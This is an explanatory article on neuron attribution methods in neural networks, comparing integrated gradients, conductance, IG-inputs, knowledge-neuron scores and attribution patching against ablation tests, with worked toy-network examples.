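# Evaluating neuron attribution methods by intervention effects on model behaviour

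## What neuron attribution is and how an intervention tests it

Neuron attribution gives each neuron in a neural network a score for how much it contributed to one of the network's outputs. Engineers use these scores to choose which parts of a model to delete to make it smaller. Interpretability researchers use them to find the few neurons behind a behaviour, and safety researchers use them to add or remove a behaviour. All three groups assume that the output depends on the high-scoring neurons. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that researchers rarely check this assumption directly. The direct check is to change those neurons, run the network again and see what happens to the output.

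### Classifiers, neurons and gradients

A classifier is a network that takes an input, say a photograph, and produces one number for each label on a fixed list. These raw numbers, called logits or pre-softmax scores, can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and car become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The same change can look quite different on the two scales. If the dog logit falls from 1 to 0, the probability of cat rises to 0.79, although the cat logit has not changed. If the cat logit is 10 and the other two are 0, reducing it to 8 lowers the probability of cat by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So it matters whether a study explains logits or probabilities. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and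 Yan, 2018), which introduced the attribution method conductance, explains the pre-softmax score of the top label.

A network's hidden layers lie between its input and its logits. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the previous list, usually by applying a simple nonlinear function to weighted sums. One such function is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A neuron is one entry in such a list, and its value on a given input is its activation. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, define a neuron broadly as a single dimension of the output of any network component. By that definition, one layer block of the language model BERT base has 768 neurons. Dhamdhere and colleagues instead take a whole convolutional filter (a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in an image) as their unit, and Eswar and colleagues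 use "neuron" for a row of a weight matrix, the weights that produce one output dimension.

We can split a network F into two parts at a hidden layer. The lower part turns the input x into hidden values h, and the upper part, g, turns those values into the output, so F(x) = g(h(x)). An intervention overwrites some entries of h and runs g on the result. The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron, ∂g/∂h_i, is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in that neuron's value. If g were 3h1 − 2h2, the gradients would be 3 and −2 everywhere. In a real network they vary with h, so a gradient measured at one point may not predict the effect of a large change, such as setting the neuron to zero.

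A language model choosing its next token (a word or piece of a word) is a classifier whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary. It produces one logit for each token. After "The parents", a competent model gives "are" a higher logit than "is". Researchers can reduce the choice to two classes by asking the model a question with two lettered options and reading only the logits of the two letters.

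### Three questions about a neuron

When people say that a neuron is "for" something, they may mean that the neuron responds to it, that an observer can infer it from the neuron's activation, or that the model's output depends on the neuron.

To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher gathers the inputs that activate it most, or constructs an input that raises its activation, and looks for what they share. This covers only the function from input to activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats the function from activation to final output as a separate problem, which may need different methods. What a neuron responds to can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that, in a fully trained ResNet-50 image classifier, zeroing the channels that respond most selectively to one class reduced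 accuracy less than zeroing channels at random.

A probe is a small separate classifier trained on a network's neuron activations. If it can predict the grammatical gender of a word, for example, the activations carry that information, but this does not show that the network uses it. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared rankings of neurons in a multilingual version of BERT. When they intervened on the top-ranked neurons, the ranking from the generally more accurate probe did worse than a simple ranking by difference in average activation. For Spanish gender in an early layer, shifting the top 50 neurons of the simple ranking towards the other gender's average changed the gender of the predicted word, and nothing else about it, in 37% of cases. The probe's ranking reached only 25%, with 80 neurons.

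In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found the same gap in a setting where the right variables are known. They trained two-layer transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to close nested brackets in the correct order. A probe could recover the nesting depth from the hidden values. Yet on the harder versions of the task, removing the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy, while blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. Further interventions suggested that the depth signal still helps work out where attention should go. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the reverse mismatch in vision transformers that count objects. A probe recovers little about the count from some middle-layer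 positions, but overwriting those positions changes the prediction.

Perhaps the clearest demonstration for single neurons comes from *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked audio-language models whether a recorded speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired, and selected the 0.5% of neurons whose firing differed most between the two groups. In one model, zeroing the neurons that fired more for healthy speakers reversed 88% of the correct "healthy" answers, while zeroing random sets with the same number of neurons in every layer reversed 16%. But classifiers trained on the random sets' activations predicted the diagnosis about as well as those trained on the selected neurons' activations. Information about the diagnosis was spread across nearly the whole model, including neurons with much less influence on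 its answers. The selection rule used only differences in how neurons respond, and only seven of the 24 sets it produced passed the test against random sets, so it took an intervention to identify which sets had a distinctive effect on the answers.

Attribution is meant to show which neurons a model's prediction depends on. As Sajjad and colleagues note, an attribution method can identify these neurons without revealing what concept they have learned.

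### The test in five steps

Scoring neurons, taking the top few and intervening on them is now a standard procedure in work on language models. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) lists its use on neurons for social bias, particular languages and cultures. Comparing methods requires dividing this procedure into five steps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows all five in an experiment on whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects.

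1. Choose the output to explain. For "The parents", Arora and colleagues take the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
2. Score the neurons. Their first method compares each neuron's activation on "The parents" with its activation on "The parent", and uses gradients at points in between. They average the scores over 300 such pairs.
3. Select some. They take the k neurons with the highest scores and repeat the test for many values of k.
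4. Alter them. They replace activations with their average over a dataset, once for the selected neurons and once for everything except the selected neurons.
5. Measure the change. On 40 pairs that played no part in the scoring, they check how much of the difference between "are" and "is" survives.

Each step involves a choice that can change the result, beginning with which output to explain. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, looked for the units that most influenced an image classifier's label "sports car". When they explained the score for that label alone, the top units picked out a wheel and the side of the car. When they explained the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", the top units picked out the hard roof. Both results are reasonable, but they answer different questions, and a neuron that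 matters for one may not matter for the other. A fair comparison therefore has to use one output, chosen before anything is ranked.

Eswar and colleagues zero the lowest-ranked rows as well as the highest-ranked. They reason that if the ranking is good, zeroing the lowest-ranked rows should barely harm the model, while zeroing the highest-ranked should severely damage it.

The change measured after removing neurons is hard to interpret without a control, since removing any set of neurons might disrupt a network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which a language model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After the researchers removed 18 neurons they had identified as a Lion King group, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When they instead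 removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, that probability was 0.91.

### Why there is no answer key

Correct scores are available only for a few networks whose workings are known in advance, so for other networks we can't use the simpler test of comparing a method's scores with the correct ones. Sajjad and colleagues observe that, without benchmarks, it is difficult even to define "correctness" for a neuron analysis method.

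When an attribution score looks wrong, the method may have made an error, or the score may be right and the network may be using unexpected evidence. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for which their method assigned credit to pixels of the leaf as well as the insect. The method may have misplaced the credit, or the network may really rely on the leaf, because an object's setting can be evidence of what it is. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) calls this uncertainty about the source of error a central obstacle to designing attribution methods. The same uncertainty applies to hidden neurons, and people have even weaker expectations about which of those ought to matter.

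An intervention gets around part of the problem because it measures what the network does, not what people think it should do. If the output collapses when a researcher silences a supposed leaf neuron, the network was relying on that neuron, however odd that seems. But altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, so a score might drop merely because the input is strange. The same worry applies to altered hidden values. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that separated this effect from faults in the model or the attribution method. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any sensible method ought to have. Dhamdhere and colleagues faced the same difficulty and used both theoretical properties and ablation.

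Ablating each neuron on its own and measuring the damage takes one run per neuron and requires no theory, but it fails to measure a neuron's true importance when other neurons can substitute for it. Ablating every possible combination of neurons would solve this problem, but it is feasible only for small sets. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons because there are only 4,096. The image network that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied has 5,484 filters, and the number of possible subsets has 1,651 digits.

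### A network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to show the failure. Let its output be

F = min(h1 + h2, 1)

where h1 and h2 are the two neurons of its hidden layer. On the input of interest both equal 1. On the baseline input, the uninformative one that serves as the point of comparison, both equal 0. The output is therefore 1 on the input and 0 on the baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network of this kind to show how a contribution can escape notice once the output has saturated, that is, reached a level beyond which further evidence adds nothing.

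Ablation here means setting a neuron to 0, which is also its value on the baseline.

| Intervention | h1 | h2 | F | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Ablate h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating one neuron at a time assigns each an importance of zero, even though the two together produce the whole output. This error can also make a ranking wrong. If a third neuron, also equal to 1, added 0.1 to the output independently of the others, single ablation would rank it first, although the other two together contribute ten times as much.

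Trained networks show the same pattern. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites earlier experiments in which ablating two neurons together often did more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each separately. In the small network, the opposite happens when neurons are switched on from the baseline. Switching on either neuron raises the output to 1, and switching on the other adds nothing. Yavuz found something close to this in three small language models. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, whose answer is "Simba", into the riddle whose answer is "Scar" moved the model towards "Simba", and the same happened with similar riddles. Across the models, copying the full group changed which answer had the higher logit in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common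 could each produce the change alone. On average, altering neurons together also had about a fifth less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

There are arguments for giving each of the two neurons a score of 0, 1 or one half. A score of 0 reflects that the output survives the loss of either neuron, and a score of 1 reflects that either neuron is enough to produce the whole output. If the scores should add up to the total change in output between baseline and input, each neuron should get one half. Removing the neurons in sequence would give 0 to the first and the full score to the second, but that depends only on which is removed first. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that variables with identical roles and identical values should receive identical scores, which rules out the unequal split but not the other three options. The intervention test doesn't settle the choice by itself,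 because a score of 0 fits the results of ablating one neuron at a time but not the result of ablating both together.

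## Scores that add up gradients along a path: integrated gradients and conductance

When both neurons of the two-neuron network equal 1, the output has levelled off and both gradients are zero, so a score based on the gradient at that point gives neither neuron any credit. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by taking the gradient at many points between the baseline input and the actual input, including points where the output is still rising. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan devised the method for inputs such as pixels. Researchers have since extended it to hidden neurons in several ways, and these extensions have similar names but can give the same neuron quite different scores.

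### Integrated gradients on inputs

Call the actual input x and the baseline input x'. The method moves from x' to x in a straight line,

γ(α) = x' + α(x − x')

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the baseline is a black image, the points on this line are darkened copies of the photograph. The score of input i, for example one pixel, is

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i dα

with the gradient taken at γ(α). The integral is the average gradient along the line, so the score is the distance the pixel's value has moved times the average effect of moving it.

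Suppose F = x1·x2, with both inputs 0 at the baseline and x1 = 2, x2 = 3 on the actual input. The gradient with respect to x1 is x2, which rises from 0 to 3 along the straight line from the baseline to the input and averages 1.5. So x1 scores 2 × 1.5 = 3, and x2 likewise scores 3. The total is 6, which equals the output. Multiplying each input by its gradient at the endpoint would give 6 to each, for a total of 12.

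The match between total and output is no accident. As α increases, the output changes at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) · ∂F/∂x_i. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the whole change in output, and integrating it term by term gives the scores, so

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x')

This property is completeness of scores.

### Conductance

Now split the network at a hidden layer as before, F(x) = g(h(x)). Every effect of pixel i on the output passes through this layer, and the chain rule divides it among the neurons:

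∂F/∂x_i = Σ_j ∂F/∂h_j · ∂h_j/∂x_i

Dhamdhere and colleagues substitute this into the formula for integrated gradients. The part of pixel i's score that flows through neuron j is

Cond_ij = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h_j · ∂h_j/∂x_i dα

and adding this up over all the pixels gives the neuron's total conductance, Cond_j.

We can arrange these quantities in a grid with a row for each pixel and a column for each neuron. Adding across a row gives the pixel's integrated gradient, and adding down a column gives the neuron's conductance. The row totals and the column totals have the same sum, so the conductances of one layer also add up to F(x) − F(x').

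This argument holds only if every route from input to output passes through the layer. In a transformer, skip connections carry information around each block, so the neurons inside one block do not form such a layer. Their conductances add up only to the part of the change in output that flows through them. Where several successive layers meet the condition, the scores in each layer add up to the full change, so adding scores across these layers would count the same change several times.

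Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, add up only the grid's rows for one region of an image to find the neurons through which that region affects the output. They did this for the right-hand light in a picture of two traffic lights. Zeroing the top 1% of neurons in a convolutional layer moved the pixel scores from the right-hand light to the left-hand one, while the network's confidence in its answer stayed high.

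### Why conductance is a path integral over the hidden layer

The formula for Cond_ij is awkward to compute because it needs the gradient of every neuron with respect to every pixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their ablation study to 100 images because they found that their implementation scaled poorly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) removed the problem with a short proof in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*.

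1. Start from the total, Cond_j = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h_j · ∂h_j/∂x_i dα.
2. On the straight line, pixel i has the value x'_i + α(x_i − x'_i). Its rate of change with α is therefore x_i − x'_i at every point, and we can write that factor as dx_i/dα.
3. Move the sum inside the integral. The factor ∂F/∂h_j does not depend on i, so it comes out of the sum: Cond_j = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h_j · (Σ_i ∂h_j/∂x_i · dx_i/dα) dα.
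4. By the chain rule, the sum in brackets is the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes, dh_j/dα.

What remains is

Cond_j = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h_j · dh_j/dα dα

The pixels have disappeared from the formula. Conductance follows the hidden layer as the input moves from baseline to actual value, and multiplies each small change in a neuron's activation by the gradient at that moment. To compute it, divide the line into n steps, with x⁽ᵏ⁾ the k-th point, and take

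Cond_j ≈ Σ_k ∂F(x⁽ᵏ⁾)/∂h_j · [h_j(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − h_j(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)]

Each point on the path requires one forward pass to record activations and one backward pass to compute gradients, and these two passes cover all the neurons in the layer.

Shrikumar and colleagues call this computation Neuron Integrated Gradients, but Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods for PyTorch, implements it as LayerConductance. The code blends the baseline with the actual input, runs the model on each blend and takes differences between successive activations, so the activations of all the neurons in the layer change together. Captum's NeuronIntegratedGradients, listed under *Neuron Attribution*, instead scores the pixels by their contribution to one neuron's activation. Someone who used it to rank neurons by their effect on the output would compute the wrong quantity.

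### The hidden path can bend

The hidden layer's activations usually don't follow a straight line even though the input does, and this affects the scores. Some neurons stay at zero for half the path and then rise quickly, and others rise and then fall.

Integrated gradients guarantees equal scores for inputs with identical roles and values, but conductance does not guarantee this for hidden neurons. In the two-neuron network F = min(h1 + h2, 1), a single input x runs from 0 to 1. If h1 = h2 = x, the output rises until x = 1/2, and each neuron has a conductance of 0.5. If the second neuron instead starts late, with h2 = max(2x − 1, 0), both neurons still equal 1 at x = 1 and play identical roles in the output. But the output now levels off at x = 2/3, so the conductances are 2/3 for h1 and 1/3 for h2, their values at that point.

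Conductance can give a neuron's contribution the wrong sign when its activation rises and then falls along the path. Suppose F = h1·h2. On the way from baseline to input, h1 first rises from 0 to 1 while h2 is 0, then h2 rises to 1, and finally h1 falls to 0.5. The conductances of h1 and h2 are −0.5 and 1, which add up to the output of 0.5, as they should. But a ranking from most positive to most negative would put h1 at the bottom, even though raising h1 can only raise the output and ablating it would remove the output.

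This weakness is related to a flaw in the theory behind integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had argued that only methods that integrate gradients along a path can satisfy completeness and three other axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this argument fails because it borrows a theorem about dividing costs among customers, which assumes that more demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as well as rise, and once scores can be negative, methods whose paths double back also satisfy the axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no input should get a negative score if the output never falls as the inputs move towards their actual values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom, 2023) later gave four sets of axioms that each single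 out integrated gradients among a class of methods. Conductance violates the extra axiom at the hidden layer in the example above, so these results do not carry over to it. Dhamdhere and colleagues defended conductance as a natural use of the chain rule and did not claim that it was unique.

One response is to move the hidden layer in a straight line. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues for this in *Interpretability* when attributing one layer's activations to those of an earlier layer, because a hidden layer's activations form a vector that we can describe in many coordinate systems. If we choose coordinates in which only one component is active, that component should get all the credit, and among monotone paths only the straight line ensures this. But a straight line through the hidden layer may pass through combinations of activations that no input produces. Conductance uses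 only activations that some input produces, although these may come from unusual inputs, such as a half-darkened photograph.

### Internal influence and the missing factor

Leino and colleagues define the influence of a neuron as its average gradient over a distribution of inputs P that the researcher chooses:

Influence_j = ∫ ∂g/∂h_j · P(x) dx

with the gradient taken at h(x). If P is spread evenly along the line from baseline to input, this becomes ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h_j dα. That is the formula for conductance without the factor dh_j/dα, so the score measures how sensitive the output is to the neuron and takes no account of how much the neuron's activation changes.

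Dhamdhere and colleagues show the consequence with a tiny network that has one hidden neuron, h = −x, and output F = h. Moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1. Conductance is −1, but internal influence is +1, because the gradient of F with respect to h is 1 and the formula leaves out the decrease in h. Internal influence also depends on the neuron's scale. If we double a ReLU neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. The neuron's conductance stays the same, but its influence halves, so it may drop in the ranking.

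Leino and colleagues reject the assumption behind this criticism. They distinguish attribution, the amount of the output that is due to a neuron, from influence, the sensitivity of the output to that neuron, and see no reason why sensitivities should add up to a particular total. In a linear model, they want a neuron's score to be its coefficient, whatever its activation. They also point out that the theory of voting power, which measures how much each voter matters, has one established index that satisfies completeness and another that does not, and the right choice depends on how independent the voters are. A practical advantage of their definition is that P can consist entirely of real images, which avoids computing gradients on half-darkened ones.

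I find the distinction reasonable, but ablation asks about amounts.

 A neuron that stays silent on an input can have a high influence, and setting it to zero changes nothing.

### Three more scores from work on language models

Recent benchmarks of attribution methods for language models rarely include conductance. In an appendix comparing the variants, Arora and colleagues call it arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, and regret that subtly different techniques have replaced it.

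**IG-inputs.** Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced this score for the connections between a language model's components, under the name EAP-IG. The baseline is a second sentence that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet" for "The keys on the cabinet". Nobody can blend two strings of text, so the method blends their embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the version for single components. For a neuron, it is

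IG-inputs_j = [h_j(x) − h_j(x')] · (1/m) Σ_k ∂F/∂h_j

with the gradients taken at m points along the line between the embeddings. As with conductance, the input moves and all the neurons move with it. But conductance multiplies each gradient by the change in activation at that step, whereas IG-inputs averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the total change. The gap between them is a covariance:

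Cond_j = IG-inputs_j + Cov(∂F/∂h_j, dh_j/dα)

where the covariance is over points on the line. If the neuron moves at a steady pace, the covariance is zero and the scores agree. If it does most of its moving where the gradient is unusually small, IG-inputs comes out too high. Arora and colleagues describe the path integral as misspecified, though a reasonable approximation when the steps are of similar size.

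A slip in their appendix hides this difference. One line of their derivation of conductance gives the neuron's path as a straight line between its two endpoint values. Read literally, this is the formula for IG-inputs. The sum just below it correctly uses the actual activations at each step.

**IG-activations**, as used in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), moves the hidden activations, rather than the input, in a straight line from their values on x' to their values on x. The score is again the total change times the average gradient, but here the neuron's activation changes at a constant rate, so the product equals the path integral.

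The formula doesn't specify whether one neuron changes at a time or the whole layer changes together. Arora and colleagues write it as an intervention on a single neuron, but the amount of computation suggests that the whole layer changes. Marks and colleagues can process any number of neurons in parallel as long as none depends on another, and the benchmark *MIB* (2025) gives the number of passes as proportional to steps times layers. Changing each neuron separately would multiply that number by the thousands of neurons in a layer. When the whole layer changes together, its scores add up to the effect of replacing all its activations at once. This effect equals F(x) − F(x') only if nothing bypasses the layer.

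**The knowledge-neuron score.** Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons in BERT that help it complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is" with the right word. They define the score by raising one neuron from 0 to its actual value, with P the probability of the correct answer:

Attr_j = h_j · ∫₀¹ ∂P/∂h_j dα

where the gradient is taken with the neuron set to αh_j. Since nothing else changes, the integral simply recovers the difference in P between the two ends. The score equals the drop in probability from zeroing that neuron alone, which a single extra run of the model would give exactly. It therefore shares the weakness of single ablation when neurons can substitute for each other.

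The published running time suggests that Dai and colleagues did not compute the score as they defined it. BERT base has 12 blocks with 3,072 of these neurons each. Scaling each neuron separately through 20 steps, for the nine prompts that express a fact, would take about 6.6 million gradient computations per fact, yet they report an average of 13.3 seconds. If they scaled all the neurons in a block together, they would need only 2,160 computations, which fits that time far better. The score would then be IG-activations with a baseline of zero.

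### The scores on two small networks

For the two-neuron network with h1 = h2 = x, conductance gives each neuron 0.5. The knowledge-neuron formula holds one neuron at 1 while the other moves from 0 to 1. The sum h1 + h2 is then at least 1 throughout, so the gradient is zero and each neuron scores 0.

A network with just one hidden neuron separates conductance from IG-inputs. Let

h = max(2x − 1, 0) and F = min(2h, 1)

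with x = 1 as the input and x = 0 as the baseline. Both h and F go from 0 to 1. The journey has three stretches.

| Stretch of α | h | dh/dα | ∂F/∂h | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | stays at 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 0 to 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3/4 to 1 | 1/2 to 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Conductance integrates the last column, which gives 4 × 1/4 = 1, the full change in output. IG-inputs averages the gradient column, which gives 2 × 3/4 = 1.5, and multiplies by the total change in h, which is 1. Its score of 1.5 exceeds the change in output because the gradient is high in the first stretch, where h does not change.

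| Score | What moves | Each neuron of the two-neuron network | The single neuron h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | the input, and every neuron with it | 0.5 | 1 |
| Internal influence along the line | the input, and every neuron with it | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| IG-inputs | the input, and every neuron with it | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| IG-activations, whole layer | the layer, in a straight line | 0.5 | 1 |
| Knowledge-neuron formula | one neuron | 0 | 1 |

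When IG-inputs breaks completeness, it can inflate some scores more than others and so change the ranking. For example, if we add a second neuron k = x to the last network and make the output min(2h, 1) + 1.2k, zeroing k lowers the output by 1.2 and zeroing h lowers it by 1. Conductance gives the neurons these same scores, but IG-inputs gives k 1.2 and h 1.5, which ranks them in the wrong order.

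Some researchers doubt that completeness is worth having. One commenter on the Apollo Research post did not think any sensible method could provide it, and saw no reason to care about gradients near the baseline. A reply defended completeness as a way to keep scores properly normalised. The examples here partly support that defence. Completeness rules out the inflated score of 1.5, but not the score of −0.5 for a neuron on which the whole output depends.

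### Choosing the baseline

All these scores except the general form of internal influence depend on a reference point, or baseline. For images, people often use black. As Lundstrom and colleagues point out, a black pixel then has x_i − x'_i = 0 and can't receive any credit, even in a photograph of a blackbird. Remedies include averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline, or from many training images. For text, Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest an embedding of zeros. Captum uses zero by default, but its developers write in *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* that users need to choose the baseline carefully.

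Work on language models often uses a paired sentence as the baseline instead, so the scores explain only the difference in the model's output between the two sentences. With "The parent" as the baseline for "The parents", a neuron that behaves identically on both gets a score of zero from IG-inputs and IG-activations, even if the model could not produce a verb without it. When no natural pair exists, Marks and colleagues set the baseline activations to zero.

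Neither zero nor the average activation is an obvious baseline inside a network. Apollo Research notes that a network given one layer's average activation generally does not compute the next layer's average activation, so scores that use averages as baselines don't add up consistently from layer to layer. Zero baselines can have the same problem, and the researchers say they have no principled way to choose.

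The natural intervention test for these scores ablates neurons by setting them to their activations on the baseline input, as Shrikumar and colleagues do. The scores of a whole layer then add up to the effect of ablating that layer, so any error for a smaller group comes from how the method divides the total among neurons. If the scores and the ablation use different reference points, a poor result may reflect only that mismatch.

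### Steps and numerical noise

A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point on the line, so it samples some of the points. According to Lundstrom and colleagues, the original recommendation was 20 to 300 gradient computations. Captum defaults to 50 steps, Dai and colleagues use 20, Marks and colleagues 10, and Hanna and colleagues 5.

In the network with the single neuron h, h has a true conductance of 1. The sum given by Shrikumar and colleagues, which uses the gradient at the end of each step, yields 0.4 with five equal steps, 0.8 with ten and 0.96 with fifty. Captum's code uses the gradient at the start of each step and yields 1.2 with five equal steps. These errors come from the sharp corner at α = 3/4, where the gradient drops from 2 to 0 in the middle of a step.

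Completeness provides a check on this error. Captum's *Layer Attribution* describes a "convergence delta", the difference between the sum of a layer's scores and F(x) − F(x'). A large delta means the calculation needs more steps. A small delta suggests the scores are accurate but doesn't prove it, because errors in different neurons can cancel. The check doesn't work for IG-inputs, because its scores can fail to sum to F(x) − F(x') no matter how many steps are used.

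On a small classifier of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that going from 10 steps to 100 changed the error in predicting ablation effects by less than 0.2% and roughly doubled the running time. Deep networks may need more steps because their gradients can fluctuate sharply between neighbouring points, a problem known as shattered gradients, and a handful of samples may then give a poor estimate of the average. Lundstrom and colleagues also prove that in networks with ReLUs there may be no fixed limit on how fast the scores change relative to the input, so two nearly identical images can receive noticeably different scores.

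Proposed remedies include averaging over noisy copies of the input and choosing a path that avoids noisy regions. Changing the path does not always help. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), the variant EAP-GP, whose path is meant to avoid regions where the output has levelled off, did not outperform EAP-IG on either of two tasks. Arora and colleagues consider integrated gradients noisy and compute-intensive on deep models, and instead use a score that needs only one backward pass.

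## Scores that need no path: activations, single gradients, relevance rules and direct readout

A path integral needs a forward and a backward pass at every step, which takes a lot of compute on a large model. Many scores don't use a path. Some use only the network's activations, some use one backward pass, and some remove neurons and measure how much performance drops. These methods take anywhere from one forward pass in total to several per neuron.

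### Activation size

The cheapest score is the average size of a neuron's activation over N inputs:

Act_j = (1/N) Σ_n |h_j(x_n)|

Ranking neurons by their activations takes one forward pass per input and doesn't require choosing an output to explain. Because the score ignores the output, it can be badly wrong. Like internal influence, it changes when we rescale a ReLU neuron in a way that doesn't change what the network computes. A very active neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero would rank near the top, although deleting it would not affect the network's output.

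One of the ways Eswar and colleagues ranked weight rows was by average absolute output. The rankings from eight and 128 text samples were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.994. But the ranking was a poor guide to which rows could be removed. Zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% in an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised perplexity to about 140,000, compared with 98 for integrated gradients.

Wanda, a score from work on pruning, adds the weights. In the version that Eswar and colleagues adapted for rows, the score of row i is

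Wanda_i = Σ_j |W_ij| · RMS(X_j)

where RMS(X_j) is the typical size of the row's j-th input. This indicates how large the row's output could be, but it still ignores what later layers do with that output.

### Gradient times activation

The simplest score that takes later layers into account is

GA_j = h_j · ∂F/∂h_j

One forward and one backward pass give this score for every neuron in the network. It estimates how much the output would fall if we set the neuron to zero, because the gradient is the rate of change and the activation is the distance to zero. Rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves the score unchanged.

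The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same as the activation falls to zero. When Shrikumar and colleagues introduced DeepLIFT, they gave the example of a unit that outputs max(x − 10, 0). At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1, so zeroing x lowers it by 0.1. But the gradient is 1, so x scores 10.1, about a hundred times too much. Just below x = 10, its score is 0.

In the two-neuron network F = min(h1 + h2, 1), both neurons score 0. These scores accurately estimate the effect of ablating each neuron alone, but single ablation misses the neurons' joint effect, so a more accurate estimate would not help.

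### Attribution patching and its false negatives

Activation patching runs the model on an input x but gives one neuron the value it takes on another input x'. It measures the effect exactly, at the cost of one forward pass per neuron. Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the same effect in one step:

AtP_j = [h_j(x') − h_j(x)] · ∂F/∂h_j

with the gradient taken on x. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover all the neurons. If we use zeros in place of the activations on x', the formula becomes gradient times activation with the sign reversed.

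Attribution patching can greatly reduce the computation needed. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count each neuron separately at each position in the text, which gives 2.7 billion neurons for the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They recommend using attribution patching as a filter, then patching the top-ranked neurons one at a time to measure their real effects. The second stage exposes neurons that have high scores but little effect, but it misses those with low scores and large effects because they are never patched. Kramár and colleagues therefore concentrated on these false negatives and found two causes.

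**Saturation.** A neuron may feed into a function that is flat at the neuron's value on x but steep closer to its value on x'. The gradient is then nearly zero even though the swap has a large effect. This is common in attention, which moves information between tokens in a transformer. Attention compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from others and applies a softmax to turn the matches into weights. When one token already has nearly all the weight, small changes to a query or key hardly matter, but a large change may move the weight elsewhere. Recomputing the attention weights exactly for each swapped query or key, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, fixes this. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

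The repair does not apply to neurons in a transformer's MLPs, the feed-forward layers that alternate with attention. For these neurons, Kramár and colleagues use the activation after the nonlinear function instead of the value that enters it. A real intervention has the same effect at either point, but using the later one removes one nonlinearity from the function that the gradient has to approximate.

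A gradient score can miss a neuron that raises the output directly but lowers it almost as much through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient puts the indirect effect at −9.99, an error of 11%, the estimated total falls to 0.01. GradDrop addresses this by computing the score once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute scores and multiplies by L/(L − 1). When the blocked layer is the one that carries the opposing effect, the two effects no longer cancel and the neuron gets a larger score. GradDrop needs L backward passes instead of one, and taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect.

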